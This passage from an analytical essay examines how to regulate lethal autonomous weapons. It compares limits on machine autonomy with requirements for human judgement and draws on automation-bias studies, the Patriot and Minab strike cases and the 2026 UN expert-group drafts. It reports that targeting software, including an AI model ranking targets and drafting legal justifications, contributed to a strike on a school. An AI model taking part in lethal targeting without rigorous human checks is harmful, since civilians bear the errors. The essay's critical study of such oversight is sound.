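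Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not support an upper limit on machine autonomy if a person can intervene during the attack. The concern that nobody will be responsible for what a machine does is also much weaker if a well-informed commander is accountable for the result.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rank the arguments, putting duties and rights before consequences. They would therefore forbid machines to kill people on their own, even if allowing it led to fewer deaths. Where no person is a target, they would consider the consequences for peace. Some defensive weapons could then attack objects with full autonomy, but weapons likely to destabilise a region could not. Someone who thinks that saving lives matters most will reject the priority given to duties and rights, and the model includes no argument that would persuade them to accept it.

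In the trench example, the case for a ban depends on whether states can trust one another's commanders to be as careful as the one described. A flat ban would give up some lawful attacks for little benefit if most commanders would be that careful, but it is much easier to defend if many would send forty drones and not monitor them. Article 36 argues for the ban but stresses that it would not be sufficient. For example, a munition that spent a whole day searching a crowded city for tanks to attack would comply with the ban.

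## Reasons to require human involvement, and how well it works

A human-involvement requirement would cover both the commander who launches an autonomous munition and the analyst who approves 400 machine-suggested targets in a shift. A ban on machines that target people would not affect the analyst. Supporters of such requirements also argue that they fit existing law, keep someone answerable for each attack, and will still make sense when today's weapons are obsolete. But a requirement protects civilians only if the people involved catch mistakes, and in several well-known cases they have not.

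### Duties that only people can have

IHL binds people and states, not machines, and the US government accepts this. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff points out that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons. She therefore thinks "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" mean much the same thing.

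This argument shows that somebody must be responsible for the judgement, but it does not show when they must make it. A building code binds the builder, who can comply with it while a machine lays the bricks. Roff similarly understands control as the processes and rules that people create for using force, above all those that determine who may authorise an attack and which tasks they may delegate. She thinks it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon merely because a person fires the mortar.

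Proportionality is probably the hardest judgement to delegate. A program may estimate well how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying a bridge depends on how the battle is going. Once the enemy has crossed the river, destroying the bridge may achieve nothing, even if the commander thought it worthwhile that morning.

### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for a wrongful killing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

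- it is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody responsible for the deaths;
- the programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might choose badly;
- the commander is not responsible for a choice that she could neither predict nor control;
- the machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are too young to be blamed. He meant machines far more independent than a munition with a fixed target profile, so the argument applies best to weapons that keep learning after launch.

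One reply is that a commander who uses a weapon she cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk, just as the owner of a vicious dog is responsible for letting it loose in a park. This seems right if she knew or should have known the danger, but it is less convincing if thorough tests gave her good reason to trust the weapon and it then struck an ambulance.

Human Rights Watch has argued that requiring meaningful human control would close the gap, because there would be a person to hold liable. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof disagrees. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she imagines an informed operator who launches a well-tested weapon that nevertheless commits what looks like a serious violation. She argues that investigators could identify who was in control but could not hold anyone criminally liable, because nobody acted wilfully. She would make states pay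 compensation in such cases.

Responsibility gaps also exist without autonomous weapons. If a shell's fuse fails and the shell lands on a market, there may be nobody to blame. The worry is that autonomy will make such cases more common. Requiring human involvement should at least make them rarer, because somebody has to find out beforehand what the weapon is likely to do. If nobody does, the requirement also makes negligence easier to prove.

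### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules from open standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because its content is fixed in advance, whereas "drive safely" is a standard because a judge has to decide afterwards what was safe on that road in that weather. Rules are easy to apply and make clear in advance what is allowed, but they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some dangerous conduct. Standards fit the circumstances better but take more work to apply and leave room for self-serving interpretations.

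Drafters can write both limits on machine autonomy and requirements for human involvement as either rules or standards. For example, they could require a machine to be "adequately predictable", which is a standard, or require a person to check footage from the last ten minutes, which is a rule.

The argument from durability is an argument for standards. The Hague Convention's rules on contact mines did not cover the influence mines that came later. If the convention had required navies to understand what would set a mine off and which ships were likely to pass, it would have covered both kinds. Similarly, a duty to know what will trigger a weapon makes sense for a heat-seeking munition and for whatever replaces it.

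The disadvantage is greater in international law than on the road. A driver with a generous idea of what is safe may have to defend it in court, but a government usually decides for itself whether its commanders exercised enough judgement, and can often keep the evidence secret.

### Crootof's floor

Crootof thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" is useful. She admits that states could read the phrase in very different ways, but governments often agree on a principle first and argue about its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty.

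Weapons law already contains standards of this kind, including the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. Crootof recalls that campaigners thought this ban already covered anti-personnel mines, while the United States replied that mines that self-destruct or self-deactivate were not inherently unlawful. She expects states to clarify what meaningful human control requires in the same way, by applying it when they review new weapons.

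The mine example also shows the weakness of relying on a standard. Most states adopted a separate treaty with an outright ban instead of settling the argument by interpreting the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and the others carried on as before. Practice has also done little to clarify meaningful human control. Roff, who helped develop the concept, wrote in 2024 that a decade of work had not produced much clarity.

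Crootof does insist that states must never interpret the standard in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. This limit is the "floor" in her title. Suppose a commander can destroy a target with either a precision-guided missile or a piloted bomber. The pilot may have more control during the attack, but if the missile would kill fewer civilians, a demand for more human control must not push the commander towards the bomber. Crootof makes the same objection to requiring a person to take an active part in every shot against incoming missiles, which could leave troops exposed.

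Crootof's floor is sensible for civilians, although someone still has to show that the more autonomous weapon does less harm. But she also rejects any definition that puts human control ahead of soldiers' safety. The three rules she wants to protect do not entitle an army to use whichever weapon is safest for its own side. If they did, they would allow almost any increase in autonomy, because replacing soldiers with machines usually makes the soldiers safer.

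The Canadian lawyer Leah West takes a stricter view, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. She thinks commanders should hold back systems that might break the law, even if this increases the risk to their own forces.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that human involvement makes a difference. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The crews had the chance to prevent both shootdowns but did not.

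In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in that phase of the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were the shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which gives an error rate of 18%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 50%. The rate also covers only engagements, so it does not account for friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

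Patriot can fire by itself while a person supervises, but it also has a semi-automatic mode in which a person must order the shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A rule that a human must approve every shot would therefore not have prevented those incidents.

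Hawley traces the failure to decisions others made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged a habit of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised routines more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who in one sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

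Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The US Navy's practice of training crews to rely on their own judgement more than the Army did failed to prevent the mistake.

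More recent incidents are harder to interpret. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) mentions that an American ship shot down an American fighter in December 2024 after mistaking it for a missile. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Some reports blamed a Patriot and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so this case is not yet evidence about automated air defence.

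### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

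In most rounds, participants then received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people trust AI too readily, while more knowledge seems to make them cautious again.

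Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures are not error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice. The survey also took place before most people had much experience with chatbots.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time.

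Those percentages understate the risk when the AI is wrong, because they appear to include rounds in which it was right. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, gives predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the AI as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described it as still in testing (4.6%). The comparison group's rate hardly differed between the two descriptions.

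The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The study counts nearly as many, 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to treat keeping a correct answer as rejecting correct advice.

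The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from training. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, and three years passed between the two surveys. The cadets were also sorting pictures for a small course bonus, with no lives at stake.

The quality of the advice also matters. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that bad. Earlier research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate, so an analyst who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

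### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The army denied letting a machine decide who was a militant, and said analysts had to check each target independently.

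Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders had chosen to require. They say this only in a footnote and do not examine the individual approvals, so the 20-second figure remains one officer's disputed account.

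The later explanation is not necessarily more reassuring, because if commanders knowingly accept weak evidence, analysts can follow instructions carefully and still approve many wrong targets. That would not be automation bias, since nobody would be trusting the software more than the commanders intended. Better training for analysts would not help much, but a rule setting a minimum standard of evidence might.

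### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, and a UN mission put the total at 157. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The school had once been part of the military base next door, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that a wall had separated it from the base since at least 2016.

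The US military was relying heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that in an earlier targeting exercise, twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

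A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which gives an idea of how much checking the military had to organise. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before.

Accounts of what caused the strike on an Iranian school have changed over the year. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also quotes officials who called the strike "human error in wartime", but it says the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

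According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it as finding that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

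Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believed a person had made the final decision.

If Petraeus is right, a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the school, but a rule requiring whoever approves a strike to have recent information about the site would have forbidden this one. The proposed limits on autonomous weapons would not have applied, because people chose the target coordinates and launched the missiles.

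CNN's and Bloomberg's reports together suggest that staff accepted a wrong recommendation from one piece of software but ignored correct warnings in the targeting platform. Both choices saved time, so pressure to work quickly may explain them better than a general trust or distrust of computers.

### Someone to blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish has warned that a person who is supposed to oversee a machine can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little real control may absorb the blame for an accident and protect the manufacturer or the institution that designed the arrangement. Crootof likewise calls the person who merely presses a button when a light comes on a likely "scapegoat".

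Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much control such a person really has. Roughly, they ask how uncertain the outcome still is once we know everything the machine did. If the outcome is hardly uncertain at all, the person contributed little. In a simplified form, with Z for the outcome, Y for the machine's output and H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

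human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program recommends attacking half of the objects it examines, and that an analyst follows its advice 98% of the time, whether or not it recommends an attack. Before we know the program's advice, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Once we know the advice, about 0.14 bits remain, so the analyst's share is 14%, although she formally makes every decision. If she followed the advice 80% of the time, her share would be 72%.

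Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading, because people often contribute little even when they have major tasks. But the measure reflects how much a person influences the outcome, not the quality of their decisions. An analyst who overruled the program at random one time in five would also get 72%, while one who checked every recommendation thoroughly and found nearly all of them correct would get a low score. A low human share is therefore a reason to examine the oversight more closely, but it does not prove that the oversight failed.

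Elish's warning is a good objection to rules that require only a person's presence or signature. It is a weaker objection to rules that also bind the people who design the system, train the operators and decide how many targets each operator must review. On Hawley's account, software engineers, trainers and commanders would share responsibility in the Patriot case.

Blame can also shift from people to machines. If the Pentagon attributed the Minab strike mainly to Maven, it would draw attention away from whoever cut the staff and let old intelligence stand. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking for the results of the investigation in July.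 Sparrow feared that machines would leave nobody to hold responsible, but in Minab there apparently were such people, although the public still did not know who they were.

### Mindful control

Some critics think the usual wording is part of the problem. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, a 2 April opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague and too passive.

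He uses "passive" to mean that an army can set up a chain of command, a checklist and an off switch without requiring anyone to think about a particular attack. The weapon is then formally under human control, even if the operator never touches the switch. The phrase hides this risk by directing attention to whether the means of control exist rather than whether anyone uses them.

Holland Michel proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "mindful human control", meaning that the operator is attentive, questions the machine and notices when they are too tired or stressed to decide well. He says this standard is measurable, but that seems doubtful, because investigators cannot observe an operator's past state of mind and "mindful" seems no more precise than "meaningful". He accepts that it may be too late to change the term, and suggests using mindfulness as a standard when investigating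 incidents.

His practical example is more useful than the new word. The weapon's interface could refuse to accept an approval until the operator has checked other sources for civilians near the target, and a log could record whether she did so. Drafters could require such a check without changing "meaningful", so the criticism supports adding precise rules to the standard.

### Repairing oversight

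Most of the researchers who document these failures think armies can reduce them. Hawley's team recommended redesigning the role of Patriot operators so that soldiers, not the software, would make the final decision to fire, and training crews to a higher standard. A Pentagon advisory board agreed in 2004 and wanted training to include confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that operators should have to qualify on a system and requalify when it changes. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but do not prove that it does.

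Warnings alone are a weak remedy. In December 2023, after many crashes involving its driver-assistance software, Tesla sent two million cars an update with more prominent alerts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and that the US regulator opened another investigation four months later. If CNN's sources are right, alerts were also ignored before the Minab strike. Software that blocks a strike until someone has looked at a recent image of the site is harder to ignore than software that only displays a warning.

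Even a compulsory check can become a formality. An army could test for this by secretly adding false targets to the list and counting how many the analysts reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. This would measure the quality of the oversight directly, unlike approval times or signatures.

Analysts also need enough time, which for planned strikes depends mostly on staffing. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. If it takes two hours, the same work requires 250 analysts. A large military can easily provide either number, so the speed of the software does not justify skipping the checks. A minimum time per target would make it harder to reduce staff, but would not ensure that analysts use the time to examine the right information.

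Such a limit would not work for a Patriot crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile. People have to make most of the judgments beforehand, when they decide which objects the system may attack automatically and when to switch that mode off because friendly aircraft are near. They can do this well only if they know how the system tends to fail.

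## How the UN draft rules combine the two limits

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent three years trying to combine both kinds of limit in one text. On 4 September 2026 it adopted "a set of elements of an instrument". These are non-binding paragraphs that governments could later turn into a treaty or a political declaration, or leave unused.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote the first rolling text in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, then a draft final report from July and a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so references to them need a date. For example, the measures for human control were in paragraph 36 in July but in paragraph 38 of a restructured version that the chair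 offered for the final week.

### The draft of December 2025

The rules in the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 begin with bans that mostly restate existing law. States may not aim autonomous weapons at civilians, or use ones that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. They may not use a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. They also may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

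After the bans comes a duty about people. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful, and states "should ensure" it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks;
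- mission parameters that the weapon cannot significantly change without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The legal assessment is a requirement for human involvement, because an investigator would have to find out whether a person made it. The perimeter and the restriction to military objects limit the machine's autonomy. If a munition destroys a dairy outside its perimeter, the breach is clear regardless of what the commander knew.

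The other measures mix the two limits. The draft sets no figures for the caps on duration, area and number of attacks, so they depend on the commander's foresight. An army could meet the provision on deactivation by giving the operator a stop button, which keeps a person involved, or by fitting a timer, which limits the machine and leaves the operator with nothing to do. A munition that nobody can recall but that disables itself after six hours would seem to comply.

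The rule on mission parameters is closer to a ceiling on machine autonomy, since it forbids something the weapon might do alone and the weapon's log could show a breach. The word "significantly" makes the rule imprecise. A munition that switches from radars to trucks clearly breaches it, but lawyers could disagree about one that extends its search zone by 300 metres to follow a moving radar.

"Military objects" was potentially the strictest phrase in the draft. Soldiers are not objects, so a literal reading would have barred autonomous weapons from targeting people, even without a separate ban. The ICRC later cited the line as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the draft did not use those words, so a state could have argued that a hotel is a military object while troops are sleeping in it.

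Nearly all the limits on machine autonomy that went beyond existing law appeared in this list of ways to ensure human control, rather than as separate rules. The words "should" and "inter alia" made the list optional and open-ended. A delegation could therefore delete a limit and argue, with some justification, that the duty it was meant to serve remained.

### Anticipated by whom?

The ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" is the hardest provision to classify, because the draft does not say who must be unable to anticipate them. For a munition whose targeting software keeps changing in flight, the ban limits how unpredictable a weapon may be. But suppose the software is stable and the officer who launches the munition has never looked at a map of the town below. A better-prepared officer could have anticipated the effects. If the ban covers this launch too, it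 is a requirement for human involvement.

The words "in the circumstances of their use" support reading the ban as covering both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC read it that way in August, as putting the existing rules against both into practice, and listed the paragraph among those it said governments had to keep.

They did not keep it. On 2 September, Israel asked to drop "anticipated" and leave only "limited". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but that lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects, since surprises are common in battle. The United States objected that the ban duplicated another paragraph, which already required states to use the weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria answered that the ban had long been in the text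 without objection and fully reflected existing law. These exchanges come from *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 that compares the June draft with the final report.

The American and Israeli objections contradict each other. The ban is redundant, as the United States argued, only if IHL already forbids using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate. Israel argued that IHL contains no such condition, in which case the ban would have added one. Deleting the ban left this disagreement unresolved.

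Israel's concern about surprises was fair, and a rule can allow for them. In the debate on a neighbouring paragraph, Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because the legal standard is applied in advance to a weapon's normal or expected use and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". Either wording would have met most of Israel's concern without removing the ban.

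### What the final report left out

The final report became public on 14 September. The table lists the main provisions of the drafts and what happened to them, as far as the magazine's comparison and the records of the last session show.

| Provision in the drafts | Kind of limit | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Mixture | Deleted |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Ceiling | Deleted |
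| Use only against military objects | Ceiling | Gone by July |
| Limits on types of targets, duration and area | Mixture | Still on the table in the final week, in looser wording |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Mixture | Deleted |
| No major change to mission parameters without a human | Mostly a ceiling | Deleted, or possibly weakened |
| Functions that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Ceiling, written as a standard | Deleted |
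| Human judgement and control | Human-involvement requirement | Reworded |

States mainly deleted limits on machine autonomy. They kept the requirement that people exercise judgement, but with less detail about what this involves. They also deleted a duty to review changes to existing weapons that affect how those weapons identify, select or engage targets. This was one of the few provisions aimed at software updates.

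The rule on mission parameters may not have disappeared altogether. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated a few hours before the adoption that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including functions for navigation and self-protection. Turkey would hardly have needed this caveat if the paragraph had no bearing on parameters. Either a weaker version of the rule survived, or delegations cut it that evening.

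Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the session to keep the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. If the remaining text lets a weapon act within parameters that a human authorised, how much it limits the weapon depends largely on how wide those parameters are. A commander could authorise "any military vehicle in the province", and the weapon could then switch from radars to trucks to tanks without changing its parameters.

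### Predictable, traceable, explainable

The predictability requirement changed from draft to draft. The July 2024 draft required effects to be "adequately predictable". The December 2025 draft dropped the word but required that people be able to anticipate the effects. By June 2026 the word had returned, with the text calling for functions that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. All four terms were removed in September.

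Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" had no clear meaning. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them later. Predictability would mean being able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour reliably under foreseeable conditions of use. Explainability would mean being able to understand that behaviour.

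Turkey objected that it is unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan was right about the July text, which called only for functions that were "adequately predictable and reliable". The complaint about meaning is stronger against "adequately" than against "traceable", because engineers can turn "traceable" into a specification for a recording device.

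The argument for explainability is that systems can have hidden faults, like the program that detected snow instead of wolves. 한겨레21 gives the example of a weapon trained to recognise fighters with rifles, which might attack a man with an umbrella. Italy argued that people who understand how a system reaches its results can find and reduce such biases. This understanding would help commanders as much as engineers, so deleting explainability weakened the human-involvement requirement as well as the limit on autonomy. Moon A-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the sessions in Geneva, told the magazine that it would now be harder to trace what had gone wrong after an accident.

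### Control, and human judgement

A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why some delegations wanted to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel said that joining the two ideas, as the old phrase does, invites readers to think of a person controlling the weapon throughout its operation. It argued that people can exercise judgement through design, planning, operating limits and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising it continuously.

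The United Kingdom also preferred the new order. It regarded human control as only one part of a wider set of control mechanisms, some of which governments apply to people and some to machines. Portugal had argued that control must be human by nature.

This dispute is partly about the meaning of "control". In September 2025, Pakistan defined human judgement as answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. It defined human control as the power to put those answers into effect by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. In the British view, a software boundary that stops a drone at a river is itself a control, while under Pakistan's definition it is a control only because a person can decide where the boundary runs.

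The ICRC was closer to the British position than its campaign for human control might suggest. It told the session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It wanted states to rule out the systems that make such control hardest, then restrict the rest. Limits on machine autonomy come first in this plan because they leave people with a task they can manage.

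One proposed addition would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore objected that this amounts to constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence. The drafters could have addressed the objection by setting different rules for air-defence guns and for munitions that circle for hours.

The adjective "context-appropriate" also disappeared from the duty. In the chair's restructured version, a separate paragraph covered the circumstances people should consider when exercising judgement, and in den Bosch's later summary of the adopted elements mentions only control and human judgement. Canada had wanted to keep the idea of context because it determines how much control is necessary and whether control should be direct. Losing the adjective itself may not matter much, because it had no fixed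 meaning and a government that wanted less control could always claim that its context called for less.

The verbs probably matter more. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "inter alia" could make safeguards optional. The ICRC likewise said that some of the measures already required only that users be able to do certain things, not that they do them. If the rule is that a user "can limit" a munition's search area, for example, an army complies by buying a munition with an adjustable search area, even if the commander leaves it at the maximum. Canada, however, did not regard the measures as obligations that a state must fulfil all at once, because different situations call for different measures.

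### What the text counts as an autonomous weapon

What remains of the two limits applies only to systems that fit the characterisation in paragraph 25. The adopted wording describes such a system as weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating it, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

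Aurel Sari criticises this formula in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In Sari's example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" contains no such test. In den Bosch told delegations that the new words meant the same thing and avoided terms they might understand differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged.

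The difference is greatest in a network. For example, a surveillance drone might spot a vehicle, a server might classify it as a rocket launcher, and a truck might fire a missile at it. Ten minutes later, a different drone might spot a target and the truck's own camera might confirm it. The autonomous weapon now consists of different machines, and nobody could have listed them beforehand.

The word "capable" broadens the scope further. Sari points out that the formula, read literally, could cover a sensor or program merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put equipment that is not a weapon through the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He says it is unclear whether the drafters intended this, though he does not call it a defect in itself.

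Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record the understanding that a system's capability counts rather than its purpose. This understanding also covers how a system engages a target. He told delegations to read the opening of the paragraph together with its subparagraph on effects. A system that can kill therefore seems to count even when an army uses it to destroy an empty truck. No delegation disputed this at that meeting. Only Turkey took the floor, and it said that it was not going to talk about paragraph 25.

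The wording about loss of life may still exclude some weapons. A drone that drops a net over other drones can select and engage a target, so it would arguably have met the December characterisation. But it can hardly kill anyone except by accident, so a state could argue that the new wording does not cover it.

The chair's statement resolves the question of purpose but not Sari's question about networks, because it does not define where one system ends and the next begins. This uncertainty matters less for a human-involvement requirement. A commander who must understand what could trigger an attack can reasonably be required to understand every sensor that feeds into it, whether or not the sensor legally counts as part of the weapon. The uncertainty is a serious problem for a ceiling on capability, because a ban on certain autonomous weapons might cover an unarmed surveillance drone. Governments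 with large sensor networks therefore have a reason to resist such ceilings under this characterisation, and a narrower characterisation might have made ceilings easier to accept.

### What governments wanted

Support for moving to negotiations grew during the last year of the talks. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 a year later. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, 66 of them were parties to the CCW. That is just over half of the convention's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

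Austria spoke for many of these states at the preparatory meeting after the adoption, which the United Nations also transcribed. It said the result fell well below its expectations and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiations, and argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the final report does not reflect all the progress made in the group but is enough to start from.

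Treaty supporters took a risk in accepting a weak text. A text that everybody has accepted is a convenient starting point, but opponents of a stronger rule can now say that the group considered one and left it out. The supporters' best answer is that the elements do not settle what a treaty would contain. The ICRC had already said in August that any binding instrument would need further prohibitions, above all a ban on targeting people.

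Russia welcomed the report but opposed the next step. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully, that it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions, and that these weapons could greatly reduce the harm done in war. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It also wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, which would leave very little for an international rule of either kind to regulate.

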